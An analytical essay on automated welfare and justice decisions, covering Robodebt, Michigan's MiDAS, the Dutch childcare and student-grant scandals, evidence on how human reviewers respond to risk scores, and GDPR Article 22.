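The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. Officials could have known this from the start, because in December 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. But the March 2015 proposal to a cabinet committee did not mention averaging, and it stated that the way officials assessed income and calculated overpayments would not change.

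More warnings followed. The commission concluded from pilot results that about 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist about wrong debts. According to a summary of the whistleblower's complaints, staff were also not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a reply less than 15 minutes after learning of the press enquiry, but it did not address the wrong debts. Self Employed Australia reprints a finding that Tudge knew the scheme was sending out inaccurate debt notices.

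Two outside bodies could have stopped the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in 2017. The questioning failed because, as the commission found, officials in both departments deceived the Ombudsman's office, partly by withholding the 2014 legal advice. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal correctly rejected averaging as proof of a debt in numerous cases, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income. The commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level welfare decisions and that the departments bring them to senior officials' attention.

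In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, federal judge Beach (2026) wrote that if the lack of a legal basis for averaging incomes was not clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017. The department continued the practice until November 2019.

### Repayment and punishment

According to the court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Ng's figure of more than 600,000 people is higher, perhaps because some counts are of debts rather than people, and one person could have several debts. The government has refunded almost all the money and cancelled the remaining debts.

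Compensation took longer. In June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 settlement of A$112 million and approved a new one, which adds A$475 million. Evidence from the Royal Commission had allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which officials misuse their power knowing that they are acting unlawfully or not caring whether they are. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone the scheme had pursued. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). If they all qualify, an average of roughly A$3,500 each will be left after the company that financed the lawsuit takes its A$35 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027, but people who want an individual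 assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

Individual officials have faced much milder consequences. Ransley reports in *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code* that 12 public servants, including two former department heads, broke the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The four who still worked for the government received sanctions such as fines, demotions and reprimands. SBS News reported at the time that there was no framework for punishing those who had left. The investigators described a chain of individual failures for which no one person was wholly to blame, which is the problem of many hands again.

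The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) recommends no prosecution of either. Key admissions came out in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's own investigation, and the law bars prosecutors from using that evidence against the people who gave it. Without it, the commission did not think a jury could convict.

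The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had "allowed cabinet to be misled" (InQueensland, 2023). The anti-corruption commission cleared him and, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

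### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it switched on in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and, when the two disagreed, sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. Someone who did not answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding that no official had reviewed. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds. Lawyers for the claimants said the software also spread a quarter's earnings evenly across the weeks, the same error as Robodebt's but over a shorter period.

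Accusing someone of fraud is more serious than claiming that they owe a debt, because fraud requires intent. A late reply to a questionnaire or a difference between two records is very weak evidence of intent.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its earlier findings. Of 40,195 made by the software alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part, 44% were wrong. Staff may have caught some of the errors, although the two sets of cases could have differed in other ways. With 44% of findings still wrong, staff involvement was a weak safeguard.

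In Michigan, the agency explained its accusations poorly and was slow to face consequences. Many people learned they had been accused only when the agency took their money, and the notices gave little detail about what they had supposedly done. The agency refunded about US$21 million, but claimants who wanted damages had to litigate until 2022, when the state's supreme court confirmed that they could sue. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement later that year. Claimants also sued the companies that had supplied the software.

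### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands a predictive model contributed to the damage but did not cause most of it. The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their entitlement afterwards. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for officials to examine. For part of that time, the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority ruled discriminatory in 2020. Officials who opened a flagged file could see that the risk score was high but not why.

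The recovery rule ruined families. If parents could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax administration reclaimed the whole year's allowance instead of the part in doubt. Someone a few hundred euros short could owe more than €10,000. Officials often decided that such parents had acted with intent or gross negligence and then refused to let them repay in affordable instalments, and some families lost their homes.

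Others had their children taken into care, which became the most painful part of the public debate. Statistics Netherlands counted more than a thousand such children but did not find that the scandal had made removal more likely than in comparable families. Many of these households were already in difficulty, which also partly explains why a sudden debt of that size did so much harm.

Explanation and judgement both failed. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the tax administration could reclaim part of the allowance instead of all of it. Parents who appealed before then had followed the correct procedure and still lost. As in Australia, there was also an internal warning. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal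 adviser at the tax administration, wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but it did not act on her advice.

A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election. Prosecutors declined to bring a criminal case against the tax administration. The government promised every affected parent at least €30,000 and has since accepted more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

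### The Dutch student-grant checks

In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis warned about the power of system designers, using Dutch student grants as one of their two examples. A later example comes from DUO, the agency that now pays those grants. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to decide which recipients to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from home.

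The profile was a fixed set of rules based on a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. It gave vocational students a higher risk score than university students. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* reports that the designers relied on their own "experiences" and "common sense", and that DUO never evaluated the result. All three criteria were correlated with ethnic background, so students from non-European migrant families were more likely to fall into the high-risk categories. Caseworkers then chose whom to investigate, using further criteria such as whether the student lived alone. Inspectors could visit without notice and question the neighbours.

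A change in the law had meanwhile lowered the standard of proof that DUO had to meet, and allowed it to fine students as well as reclaim the money. A low standard of proof compounds the effect of a risk profile, because more of the people selected for investigation are penalised even though they did nothing wrong. If inspectors mostly visit one group, most of the wrongful penalties will fall on that group, even if the inspectors treat everyone they visit the same way.

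Questioning the profile failed for more than a decade. DUO employees and students' lawyers raised concerns about bias that the agency did not properly investigate. Students usually did not know that a profile had selected them, so they could hardly ask a court to examine it. Amnesty found no sign that any court had examined the profile before October 2024, when a district court annulled a decision because of how DUO had chosen the student.

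After journalists reported the pattern in 2023, the government reacted much faster than it had in the childcare affair. The minister halted the system, commissioned outside research and apologised for indirect discrimination. In November 2024 the government announced that it would reverse every decision based on the profile and repay the students, without requiring them to appeal. Amnesty wants the government to admit that the profile also discriminated by social class, and it objects to the ministry's plan to build a new risk-based system.

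### Whether the software was to blame

Some experts think software gets too much blame for such cases. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina argues that the machine did not fail, and that people lacked judgement about its limits. Much of this is true. A clerk with a calculator could have averaged the same incomes and produced the same false debts. Officials and judges created the Dutch recovery rule, and software played little part in it. In Michigan, nearly half the findings were wrong even when staff took part.

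But the objection assumes that the policy would have existed without the software, which is doubtful for Robodebt. Before the scheme, officials reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files for each financial year. By Christmas 2016, according to the legal magazine LSJ, the department was sending more than 20,000 letters a week. At the old pace, the first 866,857 cases would have taken about 43 years, so nobody could have put the expected savings in a budget. The Royal Commission said that running the process online, with as little human involvement as possible, was critical to those savings. The Australian Public Service Commission concluded that putting the scheme right cost far more than any financial benefit it had brought.

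Automation also removed the people most likely to notice the error. An officer who calls an employer and hears that the job ended in December will not spread the wages over the following six months. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

A rule written in code also does not get the scrutiny that a rule in a statute gets. Australia's parliament had based benefits on income in each fortnight, but the department in effect replaced that rule with an annual average, without a bill, a debate or even a mention in the cabinet papers. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) finds the same weakness in the United Kingdom, where government bodies have used at least 55 automated systems that Parliament and the courts are poorly equipped to examine.

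The objection is right about where these rules came from but understates the effect of automating them. It also matters for the choice of remedy, because putting a person at the end of the process does little good if that person has to apply the same unlawful rule. Testing before launch would catch many such errors, but it helps only if someone acts on the results. Australian officials went ahead even though they had correct legal advice and a pilot that had revealed problems.

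### Australia in 2026

The Australian government has since changed some of the procedures that failed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that it has carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the law professor Terry Carney writes that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

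The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, under which agencies would explain their automated decisions in plain language and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Nothing had come of this by April, according to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026). The government has proposed a law on automated decisions, but two disputes have arisen in the meantime.

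The first concerns the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or other compulsory activities. The Ombudsman found in 2025 that the authorities had unlawfully cancelled the payments of almost 1,000 people. The law required a decision-maker to use discretion by considering each person's circumstances, and the automated process left that step out, whereas Robodebt had applied a rule that the law did not contain. The employment department had paused the cancellations, which had numbered more than 80,000 in a single year, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026).

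On 26 October 2026 the department brought the penalties back. According to Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, the department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare groups on its advisory panel reply that it has not shown how these changes prevent unlawful decisions. They add that people routinely wait more than three hours on the telephone for help with an unfair penalty. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre says that payments can still stop without human oversight. The department could settle much of this by publishing the new rules and its test results, because critics cannot check its assurances about software they have not seen.

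The second dispute is about the National Disability Insurance Scheme, or NDIS, which pays for disabled people's support. On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a bill amending the scheme. In *Robodebt encore?*, Weisenberger (2026) writes that the bill removes 240,000 people from the scheme, gives decision-making powers to a computer program and abolishes the right of appeal. The article also reports denials about the automation and the role of Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Its claim that the people behind Robodebt faced no consequences goes too far, because serving officials were sanctioned, although nobody was prosecuted.

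Unlike with Robodebt, Parliament has voted on this change. If the new law authorises automated decisions, claimants cannot defeat them by showing that they lack a legal basis, as Robodebt's victims could. A lawful formula can still give someone too little support, so it matters who can correct the result. The April article in The New Daily criticised automated assessments in which even a tribunal cannot replace a wrong decision and can only send the case back to the system for a new assessment.

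## What happens when an official or employee reviews the score

The most common safeguard against a wrong score is a person who can overrule it. The staff who took part in Michigan's fraud findings were a weak safeguard, but they were working with a faulty rule. Researchers have also studied judges, police officers and child welfare workers who had more freedom to disagree with a score, and the results vary a good deal between offices.

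### What the rules ask of a reviewer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, and Northpointe tells agencies to encourage staff to override its COMPAS score when their professional judgement differs. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that reviewers need the authority to disagree, some understanding of how the system works, and a willingness to weigh all the relevant factors.

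Green's first criticism of these policies is that people cannot do what the policies require. An agency usually adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff do, and then expects the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making their own predictions. The obvious remedies have done poorly in experiments. Explanations can make people trust a model more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

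The second criticism is that the promise of human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, but it let judges consult the score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular. There is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

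The second criticism depends heavily on the first, because if judges reliably caught the score's mistakes, the court would have been reasonable to trust them, at least on accuracy. Green adds that good reviewers cannot fix a system that would be unjust even if it were accurate.

### When a reviewer reduces the number of errors

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. A reviewer overturns 20% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones, so a wrong output is ten times as likely to be overturned. This corrects 100 errors but introduces 190 among the 9,500 outputs that were right, raising the total from 500 to 590.

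For the total to fall, the reviewer has to correct more errors than he or she introduces:

c × W > f × R

Here W and R are the numbers of wrong and right outputs, c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and f is the share of right ones. In the example R is 19 times W, so to reduce the number of errors the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, but this reviewer is only ten times as likely. The reviewer would have to overturn more than 38% of the wrong outputs while still overturning 2% of the right ones, or overturn less than about 1.05% of the right outputs while still overturning 20% of the wrong ones. This is the same as requiring that more than half of the reviewer's changes be correct, and in the example only 100 out of 290 are.

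This condition is harder to meet when the system is more accurate, so review does the most good with systems that are too inaccurate to use. If 3,000 of the 10,000 outputs had been wrong, for example, the same reviewer would have corrected 600 errors and introduced 140, leaving 2,540.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. If wrongly stopping a benefit does far more harm than wrongly paying one, a reviewer who checks only the stopped payments can reduce the overall harm while increasing the number of errors. The calculation also shows that the number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. An agency might cite 290 overrides as proof that its staff think for themselves, even though those overrides made its decisions worse.

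### Reviewers who follow the advice

Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or to act on a false alert despite evidence against it. Much of the research comes from aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, but Green also cites police officers in London, who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

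People do not always defer to machines, though. In two Dutch experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype is called selective adherence, and it was about as strong when the advice came from a human as when it came from an algorithm. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find it, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

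Police officers also seem to follow advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested Dutch officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Such officers may well reject some faulty advice, but they will also reject sound advice that goes against their intuition. A fair system therefore cannot reliably correct a biased officer.

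Selective reviewing is in one respect worse than plain deference, because it can make even a fair score discriminatory in use. A reviewer who accepts every score passes on the system's errors unchanged, but one who accepts only the scores that fit a prejudice will correct errors that harm one group and let through errors that harm another.

### Judges who overrule the score

Virginia introduced a risk score for certain drug, theft and fraud offenders in 2002. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the sentencing form recommended an alternative punishment for anyone who scored below a threshold. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the threshold with those just above it, who were otherwise nearly identical. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely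 to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the defendants who qualified.

To measure the score's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentencing for eligible and ineligible defendants before and after its introduction. Judges shifted jail and prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants, while total time stayed the same. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges better choose whom to incarcerate. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

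Part of the explanation is that judges were more lenient toward young defendants than the score recommended. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants got high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the score was introduced, the probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, and simulations indicated that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the paper, report that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Someone interested only in preventing crime would count the judges' leniency as an error, but someone who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old would call it good judging. The earlier arithmetic doesn't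 account for this kind of disagreement about which outputs are wrong.

Other overrides are harder to defend. In the courts that responded most to the score, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. This was one reason racial disparities grew in those courts, although they did not measurably change across the state.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the bail score later tested in Utah. A court employee gave each case a number as it arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the score, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Either way, the researchers knew what the score would have recommended. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*,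 analysed interim data on 1,891 cases:

| Score's recommendation | Judge's decision | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cash bail | No cash bail | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| No cash bail | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | No cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they had not seen it and in 24.5% when they had (adding up the rows in which the two differ). So the score changed some decisions, but the judges' error rate stayed the same, which means the changes did about as much harm as good. The share of defendants who had to post bail also barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%.

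An error here means requiring bail from someone who would have behaved without it, or not requiring it from someone who went on to miss court or commit a crime. Nobody can observe how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved otherwise, which is the selective labels problem again. Random assignment gets around this because the overall share of defendants who would have behaved without bail should be the same in cases where judges saw the score and cases where they didn't. This unknown share cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can tell whether showing judges the score changed the number of errors, though not how many errors the judges made.

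Following the score alone would have led to a significantly higher error rate than the judges' decisions did, both for missed court dates and for violent crime, mainly because the score recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved without it. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judges imposed it in about 25%. The county's choice of thresholds may be partly responsible, and a more lenient threshold might have done better.

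The trial also measured the reactions of particular judges, so an agency cannot assume that its own staff will react as Wisconsin's judges did. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges with other biases and examine how they would change the score's estimated effect. Still, the wider literature is consistent with the trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, most of it American, and concludes that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when the overrides help.

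### Child welfare workers who caught a fault

The best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect there, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, the worker saw a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for certain facts about the families, which made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated what the scores should have been in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

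Call workers did not follow the wrong scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators in almost 60% of the cases where the true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgement, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score in this range was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest. Even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate a truly high-risk case as they were when the label appeared.

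Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. The call itself could justify some of those investigations, but 57% is well above the overall rate of about 45%. Below the top of the scale, workers hardly distinguished overestimated scores from correct ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did well, but they suggest it helped that the workers could look up the original records, which were correct, and had learned the job before the score existed. Workers hired later might lack that experience. The workers corrected individual cases but did not find the glitch that caused the errors. Their screen displayed only the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have discovered the glitch if they had also seen the inputs.

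In Douglas County, Colorado, caseworkers mostly ignored a similar score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score for the child's risk of removal from home within two years. They looked at it after their first discussion and then made the final decision.

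When the score matched a caseworker's judgment, the caseworker said so and moved on. Caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". If an extreme score contradicted their judgment, they usually looked for flaws in the tool rather than in their own reasoning. Their objections were often valid, because the score did not take account of the new report and so could not reflect a recent injury or divorce. But some of their explanations were wrong. They assumed that a parent's criminal record affected the score, although the model did not use criminal records.

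Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team was inclined to close a report of physical abuse for lack of information, but because of the score of 16, it treated the uncertainty as a reason to investigate. Two changed decisions seem a small benefit from the system, but the recordings date from soon after its introduction, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching.

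*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial in Northampton County, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received a score alongside the usual records arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Reports are an imperfect measure of maltreatment, and they might fall partly because a child has left the home where neighbours and teachers had noticed problems. Even so, the trial is direct evidence that officials with full discretion can make good use of a score.

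The average effect across many agencies is smaller. Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight American states and found that adopting a risk tool reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children.

### Why reviewers behave so differently

Whether people defer to a machine depends partly on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, such as whether an engine has failed. People are more likely to ignore a machine when it forecasts human behaviour, because such forecasts are often wrong and people remember the failures. This fits the behaviour of the London officers, who were matching faces, and of the judges and caseworkers, who were reviewing predictions. Fraud checks are closer to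 diagnosis, so benefit officials may be more prone to defer than judges.

Reviewers also need information that the model lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that are missing from the data, such as a defendant's remorse, from distractions, such as the judge's own tiredness. Overriding a score because of a missing fact can improve the decision, but overriding it because of a distraction makes the decision worse. Allegheny's call workers had both the caller's account and the correct records. A Dutch tax official had much less basis for disagreeing with a childcare score if they could see that it was high but not why.

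The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. At that pace, one reviewer would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, to check the 10,000 outputs in the earlier example. Robodebt sent out more than 20,000 letters a week, and checking them all at the same pace would have taken about 100 full-time staff. An agency that automates to save money will be tempted to allow far less time, as some insurers do when doctors sign off denials in rapid succession. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on the machine.

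Staff may also lack the necessary skills. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals about the use of AI in British local government. The interviewees described problems that included a workforce unprepared for AI and gaps in human accountability.

Officials may also worry about the consequences for themselves if they are wrong. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. The state legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint them. A judge who overrules a high score leaves written evidence for critics if the defendant reoffends, but nobody learns that a jailed defendant would have been harmless. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision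 to close a case "because of the score".

A score can also protect a reviewer who wants to be lenient. Virginia had a separate tool for sex offenders, which could only lengthen the recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac could compare only offenders convicted of rape, but for them, incarceration rates and sentence lengths fell overall after the tool was introduced. They suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, because a judge could point to it if the offender committed another crime. This is only one possible explanation, but it shows how changing who bears the risk of a mistake could produce the opposite of what an agency intended.

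When reviewers see the score may also matter. Green considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's advice, because this has improved results in experiments. The Douglas County teams worked that way, and by the time they saw the score they had little interest in it. In Northampton County, supervisors received the score together with the case records, and it changed what they did. The two counties differed in other ways, and Northampton's trial concerned services and foster care, not only the first screening of a report. Still, making a preliminary decision may lead reviewers to ignore useful scores as well as bad ones.

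### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Elish describes a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations that built and deployed it. The term refers to the front end of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a false facial recognition match, the first known case of its kind in the United States. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief called the officers' work "sloppy" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department had also chosen to use it in a largely Black city, although the technology was known to be less accurate on Black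 faces.

The detective was partly responsible, because a more thorough investigation would probably have cleared the man. But with a 96% error rate, 96 of every 100 matches point to the wrong person. Even if detectives caught nine-tenths of those errors, nearly ten innocent suspects would remain, alongside at most four correct matches. Better detective work could have prevented this arrest but would not have made the system safe, so disciplining only the officers left the main decision, to use the system, unexamined.

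The label fits when the operator could not realistically have prevented the harm but was blamed anyway. One test of the first condition is whether a careful person with the same time, information and authority would have caught the error. A clerk with seconds per case and no access to the file would not have. The label fits Detroit only partly, because the officers could have done more. It does not fit Virginia's judges, who had the authority to disagree with the score and used it constantly, so they can fairly be held responsible for sentencing Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. It also fits Robodebt poorly, because the officials found to have misled others were senior.

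Therefore, although some human reviewers are scapegoats, others are decision-makers who would like to be seen as bystanders. To hold them to account, an agency needs a record of what they saw and why they agreed or disagreed with the score.

### Proof before adoption

Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. The agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, and would keep algorithms out of decisions that need a lot of discretion unless rigorous research showed a benefit. An agency that planned to rely on human reviewers would have to show that they can do the job. It would test the arrangement in a laboratory, first with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the algorithm.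 The agency would keep monitoring the reviewers after launch.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. After a failure, people would argue less about whether a clerk was careful enough and more about whether the agency should have bought the system. A forum would also have a named actor and a written justification to question, both of which were missing in Detroit.

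The main reply is that Green underrates reviewers. In real cases in Allegheny County, they caught many serious errors that full automation would have let through. Green mentions that result but sets it against the larger body of evidence that people override algorithms badly. Much of that evidence comes from experiments whose participants had little information beyond the algorithm's inputs. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied trained staff who had access to other information, which is closer to what a well-run agency could provide. The Northampton trial, which was not available to Green in 2022, strengthens the reply.

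But these successes do not justify a rule that accepts any human reviewer. They came from particular offices, and a similar tool achieved little in Douglas County. If anything, they make Green's demand more reasonable, because they show that an agency can meet it. The weaker part of the proposal is its reliance on laboratory tests, which cannot reproduce a judge's fear of losing office or the gradual decline in use that occurred in Virginia. An agency can learn more from a limited trial that randomly selects which cases come with a score, as in Dane and Northampton counties, while humans still make every decision.

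Such a trial shows whether the score improves decisions, but not how many of the score's errors reviewers catch. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that feeding false scores into live child abuse cases would be unethical. An agency could instead add known errors to the scores in a set of closed cases, then measure what share of the wrong scores and what share of the correct ones its staff overturn. These are the two rates in the earlier formula. Until an agency measures them, it does not know whether its reviewers are reducing errors or adding to them.

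## When the law counts a decision as the machine's

A human reviewer can change which law applies to a decision, even without ever catching an error, because several laws give people their strongest protections only when a machine decides alone. Suppose software stops a woman's housing benefit without anyone looking at her case. In the European Union this is unlawful unless an exception applies. If an official studies her file and agrees with the software, she loses that protection. The difficult case is a clerk who approves hundreds of such results an hour. If the law treats that clerk as the decision-maker, the agency can avoid the restriction by employing one person to approve the results.

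### The elements of Article 22

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended it to other decisions.

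Article 22 covers only decisions about a person, which would normally mean outcomes such as a refusal or a dismissal, not every calculation that leads to them. The decision must also rest "solely" on automated processing. In 2017 guidelines, a working party of EU data protection authorities wrote that human involvement takes a decision outside the rule only if it is meaningful and "not a token review". Article 22 therefore still applies if an official simply approves every score.

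The last condition is that the decision has a legal effect or affects the person "similarly significantly". Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect because it changes what someone is entitled to. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. It is less clear whether being picked for a fraud investigation meets the condition. Amsterdam denied that Smart Check automated any decision, but a flag could delay an applicant's money, so a lawyer could argue that the flag was already a decision with a significant effect. The city's defence would then depend on how carefully an employee checked the flag before the investigation.

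An organisation may still let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

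Article 22 does not apply if an official properly reviews the score before the decision. When it does apply, it guarantees the claimant a human review after the decision. If courts accepted a token review beforehand, the claimant would lose the right to a real one afterwards.

### When the score is itself the decision

Banks often buy scores from other companies to help them decide on loans. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, provides lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and maintained that only lenders made decisions.

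On that view, nobody had to give a proper explanation. The lender could name an employee who had made the decision, but that employee did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but it had supposedly not made the decision.

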